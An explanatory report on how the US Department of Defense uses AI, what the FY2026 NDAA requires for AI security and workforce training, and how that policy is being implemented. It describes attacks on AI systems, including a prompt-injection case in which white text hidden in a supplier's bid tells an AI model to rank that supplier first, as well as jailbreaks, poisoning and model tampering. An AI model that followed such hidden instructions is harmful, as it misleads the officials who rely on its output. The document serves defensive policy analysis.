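# Secure use of AI in the US military: what the law requires, how staff are trained, and what the training can achieve

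## AI in the US military and the people who use it

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, uses artificial intelligence (AI) for office work, computer network defence and target selection. About three million service members, civilians and contractors work for the department, and more than half of them had used its main AI portal by September 2026. In December 2025, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, to order DoD to write a department-wide AI security policy and train its workforce to identify and mitigate weaknesses specific to AI systems.

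### What the department uses AI for

Most staff encounter AI as a chat assistant. They type a request, and a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, writes the answer. One example is ChatGPT Mil, the military edition of OpenAI's assistant. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DoD offers it for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also set up a version of it for recurring chores such as filling in travel forms.

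An AI agent can take actions as well as produce text, such as sending messages, running code or changing settings. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, created Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs that its human specialists do. The task force started with about a dozen people under a colonel. By October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the task force builds and trains each agent, then lets it operate in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. People check its work, retrain it and over time admit it to the Army's part of the live network. A new agent is allowed to do very little, and the command loosens the limits as the agent improves. Eubank said that none had "strayed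 to this point". This is a commander's account of a programme that was then six months old. It also concerns agents that go astray by themselves, which is a different problem from agents that obey an intruder.

Software that interprets sensor images has the longest history of the three. DoD began Project Maven in 2017 to have algorithms pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video. Analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan had sifted such footage by hand, Stanley (2026), the head of the department's central AI office, told the House of Representatives in testimony. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting targeting timelines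 "from days into seconds". Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands the following month (Terrill, 2026). An error in this system can contribute to a strike on the wrong building, and the faster the process runs, the less time people have to catch the error.

### GenAI.mil

DoD gives its whole workforce access to commercial models through the GenAI.mil portal. The portal opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. From the start, the department offered free training to build "confidence in using AI" (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). CDAO is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the central AI office that Stanley heads. Some staff at first doubted that the tool was genuine. According to an account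 on Joint Base San Antonio's website, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that it was, and that Hegseth wanted everybody to use it.

On 31 August 2026 DoD added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to the portal. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms prohibiting its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. DoD demanded access for any lawful purpose and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled that designation illegal in August, as Vincent reported, but Claude was still not on the portal at the end of that month.

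Use of generative AI in the department has grown quickly. Before the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people there used it, mostly on models that military laboratories had put together. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and over 1.6 million by June, according to CDAO. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the total at 1.7 million and estimated that half a million of them used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The same week, a top DoD official was cited for a larger figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures conflict, since the users in one week cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on. One figure was probably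 out of date, or the officials were counting different things. On either count, the workforce that needs security training is far larger than the department's technical staff.

Many of these people also build agents. A senior official counted 100,000 agents on the portal in the spring of 2026. In May, the Department of War wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*. Army Cyber Command has a colonel and a sandbox for its agents, but a clerk who sets one up has neither and depends on whatever limits the portal imposes.

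The May announcement covered a further step, moving commercial models onto classified networks. DoD made agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the department's grade for cloud systems that hold secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for systems with more highly classified material. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling details. In September, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a future development.

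### How a model gets from data to an answer

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Developers feed the model an example, measure how far its output is from the right one, and shift each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. If *L* is the error, *w* a weight and *η* a small step size, the rule for one step is

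*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

and training repeats it over an enormous number of examples. For an image recogniser, the right output is a label that a person has given to a picture. For a language model it is the next fragment of a text. Language models then go through further rounds of training, in which sample answers and ratings of answers teach them to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. It comes out of the examples, so anyone who can slip examples into the data has some influence over what the model will do.

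Developers then store the finished weights in a file, often many gigabytes in size, which they copy, sell, adapt or post on public websites for others to download. Anyone who can edit this file can change the model. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when someone opens the file.

In deployment, engineers load the model file onto a server, write standing instructions for it, and link it to document stores or a search engine. If it is an agent, they also give it accounts and tools. Before the system goes into use, a DoD official has to formally accept the remaining security risk by granting an authorization to operate. The connections matter as much as the model because they determine what a successful attacker can reach. An agent that can only read a calendar can do less harm than one that can also send mail.

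When somebody then prompts the model, the surrounding software combines the engineers' standing instructions, the user's request and any documents, emails or web pages the system has fetched into one long text. The model processes this text as a single sequence and computes a continuation. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to respect the marks, but this is only learned behavior and can fail. The weights do not change during this process, so an attacker at this stage does not need access to the model and only has to get text into its input.

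Gemini for Government works this way. It retrieves documents and checks its answers against Google Search. At the launch, CDAO presented both features as protection against invented facts. They probably do help with that, but they also bring text written by strangers into the model's input.

### Why ordinary cybersecurity leaves a gap

A vulnerability in conventional software is usually a mistake in an identifiable place. For example, a programmer may have forgotten to check the length of an input or left a password in a file. The vendor corrects the code and releases a patch, which fixes the vulnerability for everyone who installs it. Further defences, such as passwords, encryption, firewalls and virus scanners, are meant to keep out unauthorised people and harmful code.

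AI systems need all of this too. An attacker with a stolen password can log in to an AI portal as easily as any other, and someone who gains access to the server can copy the model's weights. But attackers can also subvert a machine-learning system even when its code has no mistakes.

A logistics officer might ask an AI assistant to compare three bids, one of which contains a sentence, in white type on a white page, telling any AI model to rank that supplier first. The officer is authorized to open the file, the virus scanner finds no harmful code because there is none, and the firewall detects only ordinary traffic. The assistant works as designed, taking in text and continuing it, but its ranking may still be wrong, and there is no line of code a programmer could correct. The developer can retrain the model to resist such sentences, which makes the failure less likely, but a new wording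 could still cause it.

Every tool on GenAI.mil is cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data. Impact Levels grade the cloud environments that hold the data, so the clearance is good evidence that outsiders will have trouble getting at a user's files. It is very little evidence of how the model will respond to a hostile instruction inside one of those files, although the launch statement concluded that the clearance makes the tools "secure for operational use".

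### Who is responsible for what

Congress sets the department's duties, provides the money and can hold officials accountable. The department's Chief Information Officer (CIO) is responsible for its networks and for cybersecurity policy and training, so much of the work on AI security falls to that office.

A different office is responsible for spreading the use of AI. The memorandum that created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer in 2021 made its holder the senior official for "strengthening and integrating data, artificial intelligence, and digital solutions", as quoted in Congressional Research Service (2025). In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed the post under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to CDAO (2025). The department's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the office further work on adoption. Because one official has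 the mandate to spread AI quickly and another writes the rules for securing it, a policy on AI security has to bind both.

The Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026. The office's stated responsibility is to put AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) points out that the new name marks no technical advance and leaves existing law unchanged. Anyone looking for the office's legal duties still has to search under the old name. The office's staff have also become harder to identify, because its website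 now lists only its head and principal deputy, and in late November spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

The National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has run an AI Security Center since 2023. The center studies how adversaries attack AI systems and publishes guidance for the government and for defence companies. The military services train and equip their own people and run their own systems, including Army Cyber Command's agents. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force have adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred enterprise system.

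The unit commander is at the end of the chain. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires fielded systems to be robust and controllable. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, commanders "remain accountable" for seeing that the memorandum's obligations are met. A commander typically did not choose the model, cannot inspect its weights and had no part in its authorization. But a commander can influence who in the unit uses the system and for which tasks, whether those people have taken their training, and what happens when one of them reports something odd.

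### Three questions

To judge whether the order of Congress has made the department safer, one needs separate answers to three questions:

1. Did the staff take the training?
2. Can they recognise an attack?
3. Does the system withstand one?

Course records show only who attended. The logistics officer may have a certificate on file and still pass the doctored bid to the assistant without checking it. Only a test, preferably an unannounced one, can show whether people recognise attacks. Even staff who spotted every suspicious document could not see a flaw that somebody had planted in the model's weights months earlier if the model had answered correctly ever since. If the assistant can rank bids but cannot award a contract, the damage is limited even when nobody notices anything wrong.

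## What Congress ordered and by what dates

The House passed the NDAA for fiscal 2026 by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025. The Senate passed it by 77 to 20 a week later, and President Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Most of its deadlines on AI security are counted from that day. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the whole department, section 1513 sets terms for the AI the department buys, and section 1515 changes the cybersecurity course service members and civilian staff must take.

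### The department-wide policy

In section 1512 Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to "develop and implement" a policy on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning throughout DoD. The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. The policy has to address five things:

1. protection against security threats specific to AI and machine learning
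2. security measures throughout the life cycle of a system
3. adoption of security frameworks that industry recognises
4. standards for governing, testing, auditing and monitoring systems, so that they resist corruption and unauthorised manipulation
5. training requirements for the workforce

Congress named seven AI-specific threats:

- Model serialization attacks hide harmful code in a model's file.
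- Model tampering changes a model's weights, files or settings without authority.
- Data leakage exposes information that should have stayed inside the department, for example through a model's answers.
- Adversarial prompt injection feeds a language model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, like the white sentence in the supplier's bid.
- Model extraction copies a model's behaviour, or recovers its contents, by means of many queries.
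- Model jailbreaks are prompts with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Supply chain attacks compromise something the department obtains from outside, such as a model, a dataset or a software library.

The act defines none of these terms, so the policy's writers must decide, for instance, whether "data leakage" includes pasting a sensitive document into an approved chat tool, as a sergeant might do.

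The training duty in paragraph (b)(5) is to prepare personnel to "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities" specific to AI and machine learning. This wording describes an ability, and course records do not show whether personnel have it. But Congress placed the duty in a list of things the policy must address, so DoD could argue that it complied as soon as it wrote training requirements, before anyone had attended a class. The word "implement" at the start of the section counts against that reading.

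Section 1512 also orders a review of how effective the department's AI security practices are, and a report on the findings to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers by 31 August 2026. The report must cover current practice, gaps in protection against AI-specific threats, and the risks from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from foreign countries of concern. It must also examine commercial products that protect AI systems while they run, compare the department's policies with industry frameworks, recommend improvements, and list any further powers, money or legislation the department needs.

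Congress set the deadline for the policy about eleven weeks before the deadline for the report on whether existing practice works, so the policy's writers could not count on having the findings. The reviewers also could not learn much about a policy that was at most eleven weeks old, and Congress asked for this report only once.

### Rules for the AI that the department buys

Section 1513 covers AI that DoD acquires, defined broadly to include source code, weights, the data behind a system and even the software that evaluates whether the system is trustworthy (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for this AI. DoD must then amend its contract rules, or "take other similar action", to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems to comply. The law firm Crowell & Moring called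 the order an "important first" in a note to clients, *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

Congress wanted the framework to build on existing standards as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking its contractors' cybersecurity. The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. The Secretary also has to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development, so any official who finds a requirement burdensome can cite the statute to argue against it.

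The framework must also address risks "to and by" DoD's workforce, including insider threats. It must cover training in AI security awareness and in AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities, and provide for a "continuum" of professional education in AI security. This is more detailed than anything in section 1512, since it at least separates general awareness from expertise. But the training clause does not specify whether the training is for DoD's own staff, contractors' staff or both, and the section requiring the framework can be enforced only through contracts.

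Congress set no date for finishing the framework. It asked only for an update on progress by 16 June 2026.

Section 1532 bans DoD from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and covered nations including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but allows case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 creates a team from across the department and gives it until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethics, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

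### Where the act covers poisoned data

The seven threats in section 1512 do not include data poisoning, in which an attacker places chosen examples in the data a model learns from. A Congressional Research Service summary seems to confuse this section with section 1513. It lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts as risks that the section 1512 policy must address, but both terms come from section 1513, which mentions "counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks" under supply chains. The summary also attributes to section 1512 an instruction to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks that is actually in section 1513.

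The mistake matters because the sections differ in scope. Suppose an Army unit trains an image recogniser on its own drone footage. No contractor is involved, and it is doubtful that the department has "acquired" anything, so section 1513 may not apply. Section 1512 probably does. Its seven threats are only examples, because the word "including" introduces them, and poisoning is plainly a threat specific to systems that learn from data. The element on testing and monitoring also calls for protection against corruption. If the bad data came from a vendor, the poisoning would also count as a supply chain attack. A policy that ignored poisoning would be hard to defend, but an official who took the seven threats as a complete list could easily write one.

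Both sections also omit adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as subtly altered images, that cause a model to misinterpret them. This omission has drawn less notice than the first. The nearest phrase is "adversarial tampering" in section 1513, but that more naturally means changing a system than fooling it. The act does name prompt injection and jailbreaks, but these are mainly problems of language models. Adversarial examples are at least as relevant to image software like Maven's. Here, too, the policy's writers have to rely on the word "including" to cover them.

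### The cybersecurity course

The single sentence of Section 1515, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), requires the Secretary, acting through the CIO, to revise "the mandatory training on cybersecurity" for service members and civilian employees within one year, by 18 December 2026. The revised training must include content on the "unique cybersecurity challenges posed by the use of artificial intelligence".

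The clause originated with Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state who sat on the House Armed Services Committee for 22 years. In 2019 he secured a provision that required DoD to write an AI education strategy. In September 2024 he introduced the *Next Generation Military Education Act* (2024) in the House. Under the bill, DoD would offer online courses on AI, expand a learning platform called Digital On-Demand, and add information on "the risks and threats of artificial intelligence" to its annual cybersecurity courses.

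Only some of this became law that year. ETO, the group that runs the AGORA archive, listed the AI provisions of the fiscal 2025 act. The list includes the online courses and Digital On-Demand, as sections 222 and 232, but no clause on cybersecurity training. The press release *Larsen, Elfreth Secure AI Provisions in Defense Policy Bill*, from Larsen's office, first counts the training clause among three provisions that became law in 2024, but later calls it the last one still to become law. ETO's list supports the second version.

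Congress also cut detail from the provisions it adopted. Larsen's bill had specified what the online courses should teach, including awareness of attempts to deceive people with AI-generated content. The enacted text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 222* requires only courses on foundational concepts and on responsible and ethical use. DoD must make these courses available, but taking them is optional.

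The training clause reappeared in June 2025 in a subcommittee draft of *H.R. 3838*, the House Armed Services Committee's next defence bill, under a heading that referred to "Annual Cybersecurity Training". The draft also contained an earlier version of section 1512. The committee's summary described this version as requiring a software bill of materials (an inventory of a system's components) for AI. The enacted section 1512 has the same title but a much wider scope, and it does not mention a bill of materials.

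On 9 December 2025, Larsen and Sarah Elfreth of Maryland introduced the training clause in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *AI Training for National Security Act* (2025), which used the phrase "mandatory annual training". House and Senate negotiators had released their compromise version of the NDAA the previous Sunday, MeriTalk reported. CyberScoop's *Defense bill addresses secure phones, AI training, cyber troop mental health* described the training in that version as mandatory, without the word "annual". The enacted sentence also omits "annual" but otherwise matches the Larsen and Elfreth bill word for word. The heading omits the word too, so a drafting error is unlikely. On the day of the House vote, Larsen still publicly described the measure as concerning annual training.

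As enacted, section 1515 requires DoD to revise the content of its course once. It does not set how often people must take the course, so DoD can change the frequency without breaching this section, though other rules may apply. The section also does not require later updates. DoD could finish a module in December 2026 and leave it unchanged for five years and still comply, even though attackers' methods will have changed long before then.

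The phrase "posed by the use of artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous, because Congress did not specify whose use it meant. It could mean use by an adversary who writes phishing emails with a language model, or by a DoD clerk whose AI assistant reads a doctored document. Elfreth's comments in the press release, about AI outpacing the country's ability to counter cyber threats, fit the first case better. A lesson on fake voices and AI-written emails would arguably comply with section 1515 without covering prompt injection. Section 1512 is a stronger basis for demanding training on prompt injection, because its training duty refers to vulnerabilities specific to AI.

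### What the act leaves open

The law is unclear about who must receive training. Section 1515 covers service members and civilian employees but omits contractors. Section 1512 refers to "the workforce of the Department of Defense" without defining it. None of the training provisions separates people who only chat with a model from those who build agents, buy systems or approve them for use, although "mitigate" must mean something different for each group. A developer can restrict what an agent may do, but a clerk who notices a strange answer can do little except stop and report it.

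Congress set no standard of performance either. It required no exam, pass mark or practical exercise, so DoD could claim to have "prepared" its personnel whether it gave them a ten-minute slide show or a week of simulated attacks.

The law requires little measurement. The report under section 1512 must assess security practices in general but need not include a separate finding on training. Section 1513 requires "metrics for measuring progress and effectiveness", but only for its own framework, which has no due date. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program for fiscal 2027, which might provide some of the missing evidence.

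None of the three sections comes with funding. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) states that the NDAA does not itself provide funding, which Congress appropriates in separate laws. The section 1512 report must identify further resources that DoD needs, and the section 1513 plan must name funding mechanisms. Until Congress funds such requests, AI security training must share the existing budget with DoD's other activities.

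Nothing happens automatically if DoD misses a date for the policy, the report or the course. By contrast, section 1509 of the same act limits spending on a major command-and-control initiative until the Secretary delivers a framework for it.

### What has appeared so far

| Requirement | Section | Due | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy | 1512 | 16 June 2026 | No public trace |
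| Update on the procurement framework | 1513 | 16 June 2026 | No public trace |
| Report on AI security practices | 1512 | 31 August 2026 | No public trace |
| AI content in mandatory cybersecurity training | 1515 | 18 December 2026 | Basic AI training in development; link to section 1515 unconfirmed |
| Assessment framework for AI models | 1533 | June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Procurement security framework | 1513 | No date | No public trace |

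More than five months after the deadline, the Department of Defense (DoD) had not publicly identified any document as its section 1512 policy. Its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) covers similar topics but predates the act by five months. The closest new document is an instruction on software development that the CIO, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction requires some developers to be trained on flaws common in AI-written code, which is a different subject from attacks on the AI itself.

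There is even less public evidence about the report to Congress. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still to be delivered three weeks before it was due, and no public sign of its delivery has appeared since.

DoD may have complied with the law despite this silence. Congress did not require the department to publish the policy, and the two committees that receive the report may not release it. DoD may also have spread the policy across several internal documents. The committees' members and staff can find out whether the policy exists by asking, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is confidential or missing.

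The outlook for the procurement framework is mixed. An analysis in Lawfare identified AI cybersecurity as an area where Congress and the Pentagon appear to agree, citing Hegseth's January definition of responsible AI, which includes AI "employed securely". But Congress wanted the framework to extend CMMC, a scheme that may now change. On 13 July the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which was due to start on 10 November, and began a review meant to reduce the burden on contractors while preserving cybersecurity, the Washington Examiner reported.

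Officials have described plans for AI training. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that Mark Gorak of the CIO's office announced in November that every cybersecurity role in the department would have AI "as a fundamental requirement in training". That workforce numbers about 240,000, or 8 per cent of DoD's people, while section 1515 applies to all service members and civilian employees. Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, described something closer to a general course. Eleven days before the deadline, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that Morgan said DoD was creating some "very basic" but required AI training. It is unclear whether this is the revision that Congress ordered, because section 1515 gives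 that job to the CIO, and "AI training" can mean lessons in using the tools or in securing them.

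## Turning the law into department policy

In section 1512, Congress ordered an AI security policy but did not specify the type of document. The type determines who signs the policy, whom it binds, how long it takes to produce and whether outsiders can read it.

### Ranks of document

DoD makes its lasting rules in documents called issuances. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) describes five kinds, four of which could hold an AI security policy:

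| Document | Purpose | Usual length limit | Who signs | Working days, after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Policy and responsibilities at the highest level, without procedures | 12 pages | Secretary or deputy secretary | 160 to 192 |
| Instruction | Policy within one senior official's field, with general procedures | 50 pages a volume | That official | 160 to 192 |
| Manual | Detailed procedures for carrying out a directive or instruction | 100 pages a volume | That official or certain senior subordinates | 160 to 192 |
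| Directive-type memorandum | Any of these jobs when time is short; normally lasts two years | 20 pages | Depends on the content | 91 |

Congress allowed 180 calendar days, or just over 120 working days. An instruction on the normal timetable would have been late even if a finished draft had existed on the day the act became law. A directive-type memorandum would have left about six weeks for drafting. Officials can agree on a faster timetable for a document required by law, but for an instruction they would have to shorten the 30 working days that other offices get to comment and the 30 that the department's lawyers get for their final review.

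The CIO can sign a cybersecurity instruction that assigns tasks to other senior officials, including the under secretary who oversees the central AI office. But dividing duties between senior officials in a new way, beyond what their charters cover, requires a directive from the Secretary or deputy secretary. An instruction binds the military departments, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defence agencies. It does not bind contractors directly, so DoD has to put the same duties into their contracts.

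The Secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process. DoD posts such memoranda on a website where only holders of a department access card can open them, but it lists its issuances publicly, giving the number and, where possible, the title of even classified ones. The lack of any public trace of the section 1512 policy therefore makes a dedicated instruction unlikely. The evidence fits better with a memorandum, scattered internal documents or no policy at all.

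### A separate policy or additions to existing rules

Before a DoD system goes into use, its owner takes it through the Risk Management Framework. The owner first rates how much harm would follow if information leaked, someone altered it or the system stopped working. Cybersecurity staff then choose controls from a standard catalogue, install them and check them. Each control is a single safeguard with a code, such as AC-6, which limits every user and program to the permissions they need. An official then decides whether to grant the authorization to operate. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

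Adding AI to this process would save effort, because the process already has trained staff, a standard file of evidence and an official with the power to refuse. A new policy could also contradict existing rules. CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a DoD information centre, sets out rules on many subjects, including incident handling, biometrics and the qualification of cyber staff. David McKeown, a senior DoD security official, told Federal News Network some years ago, "I'll augment my cybersecurity guidance" to cover AI systems. But he thought that many concerns about AI lay outside cybersecurity and needed a "higher level construct".

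There are three arguments for a separate policy. An AI system can have every required control in place and still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's bid. Section 1512 also requires workforce training, which is much broader than the approval of any one system. And a congressional committee can check one document more easily than amendments to a dozen others.

A short instruction that assigns duties, combined with technical guidance that the CIO can revise quickly, would provide most of both advantages. An instruction can remain in force for ten years, and a substantive change takes 98 to 120 working days, so a list of attacks in it would soon be out of date. The Risk Management Framework is also changing. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct based on continuous monitoring. A policy that prescribed each step of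 the older process might need rewriting within a year or two.

### What the existing documents make people do

The fullest guidance is the CIO's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which the Department of Defense issued in July 2025. It divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The system owner must obtain an authorization to operate for the infrastructure. The model needs only an assessment. The team adds evidence about the model's origin, training and test results to the infrastructure's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization, although the authorizing official can insist on one. This saves a lot of time when a vendor releases a new version, but it also means the model gets the lighter procedure even though its behaviour changes more than the infrastructure's.

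The guide is less helpful for stopping a particular attack. It lists 23 threats to systems in use, with only one general paragraph on mitigation alongside them. About 120 controls follow, marked as applying to the infrastructure, the model or both, but none is linked to a threat. The list includes "injection attacks" without defining them, and none of the guide's threat tables mentions jailbreaks or model serialization attacks by name. An earlier DoD overlay for AI had a similar weakness. Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data* described it as "vague about what to look for".

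Most of the guide's threats come from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue and adds new attacks as researchers demonstrate them or observe them in real use. ATLAS is not binding, but it gives testers a common vocabulary and a list of techniques to try. A policy could require tests against the current ATLAS entries instead of copying them into a table that would go out of date.

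The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is writing control overlays for AI. An overlay selects the controls that one kind of system needs from the general catalogue and adapts them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) plans five overlays, for chat assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. Once finished, they could give a system owner a much shorter list than the one in DoD's guide. So far, NIST has posted a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, the kind that classifies images or forecasts failures. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard moderate set of controls in place, so the overlay would add to ordinary cybersecurity. The overlays for assistants and agents, where prompt injection matters most, are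 not yet available, so a DoD policy written now can only require staff to adopt them when they appear.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the CIO's instruction on software, is the only one of these documents that contains orders. It has been in force since 8 September. A person must review and approve any change AI makes to code that is critical to security or safety. Developers may not put non-public information into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. They must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Components must obtain a contractual guarantee that the vendor will not train outside models on government data or prompts, and they must be able to audit how staff use the tool. They must also set performance benchmarks for every "AI-enabled capability", check performance against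 them before deployment and monitor it during use.

The instruction also makes the tailoring guide partly binding. Components may write DoD's proprietary software only with AI tools whose developers met the guide's cybersecurity requirements. But the guide lets "stakeholders" choose which of its controls are appropriate and feasible, so two components could follow the same instruction and set quite different requirements for a vendor. A component can also ask for an exception to the instruction. The rule concerns tools for writing software, so it does not help the clerk whose chat assistant reads a doctored document.

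Code.mil's working-level advice, *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, warns teams planning to run software at Impact Level 5 that what they produce must meet that level's constraints, even if they develop it in a less protected environment. It also advises them to keep AI output away from classified and sensitive data until they have validated the safeguards for that type of data.

### Central rules or discretion for the services

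Under the tailoring guide, each DoD organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. The services have good reasons to want this. Army Cyber Command's agents, a targeting system and a travel-form assistant can do very different kinds of damage, and the people who run these systems know best how much harm a failure or a delay would cause.

The services share the portal and many of the models on it, so a prompt that defeats a model in the Navy will probably defeat the same model in the Air Force. To avoid repeating tests, DoD also wants authorizing officials to accept one another's evidence, a practice it calls reciprocity. If each organisation sets its own tolerance, a system approved under lenient standards can spread to organisations that would have been stricter. The guide tells the receiving official to check that the evidence suits the new use, but an official under pressure to move quickly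 has little reason to check thoroughly.

Central rules therefore make most sense for what the services share: how to test a model, what evidence to record and how to report an attack. Each service can then decide where to use the model and what to let it do. Services should be free to set stricter limits than the central rules do, but any looser limit should require a written exception that someone outside the service can see.

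### Fixed controls or tested results

A policy can require people to install particular safeguards or to show that an attack fails. An inspector can check required safeguards quickly, and a small unit without AI specialists can install them. Requiring particular safeguards works well for permissions, logs and backups. For example, an assistant with no access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever text it reads.

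A checklist works less well for the model's behaviour. Staff may install an input filter and mark the requirement as met, though the filter stops only the wordings its designer thought of. A test gives better evidence, but it is expensive, covers only the attacks the testers tried and loses much of its value when the vendor changes the model.

DoD already uses both. Its software instruction requires continuous or periodic adversarial security testing, with separate events run by independent government testers. The instruction does not set a pass mark, and the tailoring guide says there is no single answer to how much evidence is sufficient. The policy's writers could prescribe controls on what a system may reach and do, and require test results on how its model responds to attack. They would then have to decide who sets the pass mark. If the office that wants to deploy a system also sets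 it, the test will not restrain that office much.

### The 30-day objective

LawAI, a legal research organisation, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require DoD to develop standards and safeguards. Three weeks after the president signed the act, Hegseth came out firmly in favour of faster adoption.

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its central AI office to arrange with vendors for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Delivery within that time was to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a Barrier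 Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

That board cannot waive section 1512's requirement to have testing standards, because Congress imposed it. But it could probably waive a two-week adversarial test that the CIO had chosen as the standard, since the act mentions no such test. The policy's writers can partly protect a requirement from being waived by tying it explicitly to the wording of the law.

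The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would put into law an objective of deploying AI on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public availability. A subcommittee's text from May 2026 would create a framework for doing so, in a section also numbered 1512. The text makes more provision for security than the strategy does. The framework would have to include adversarial testing and supply-chain checks, comply with existing test rules and fit in with the 2026 security policy. However, the required metrics cover only how long evaluation, authorization, deployment and updates take. The annual reports to Congress would cover progress towards the 30-day objective, but the text would not require anyone to report how many models failed a security test.

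Speed can have security benefits as well as military ones. Developers often train a new model to resist attacks that worked on the old one, so a delay can leave staff with the more vulnerable version. Staff who find the official tool outdated may also turn to a private account, where DoD has no control over the data. Thirty days may be enough, because the infrastructure already has its authorization, testers can automate many of their attacks, and a vendor can give testers access before the public release.

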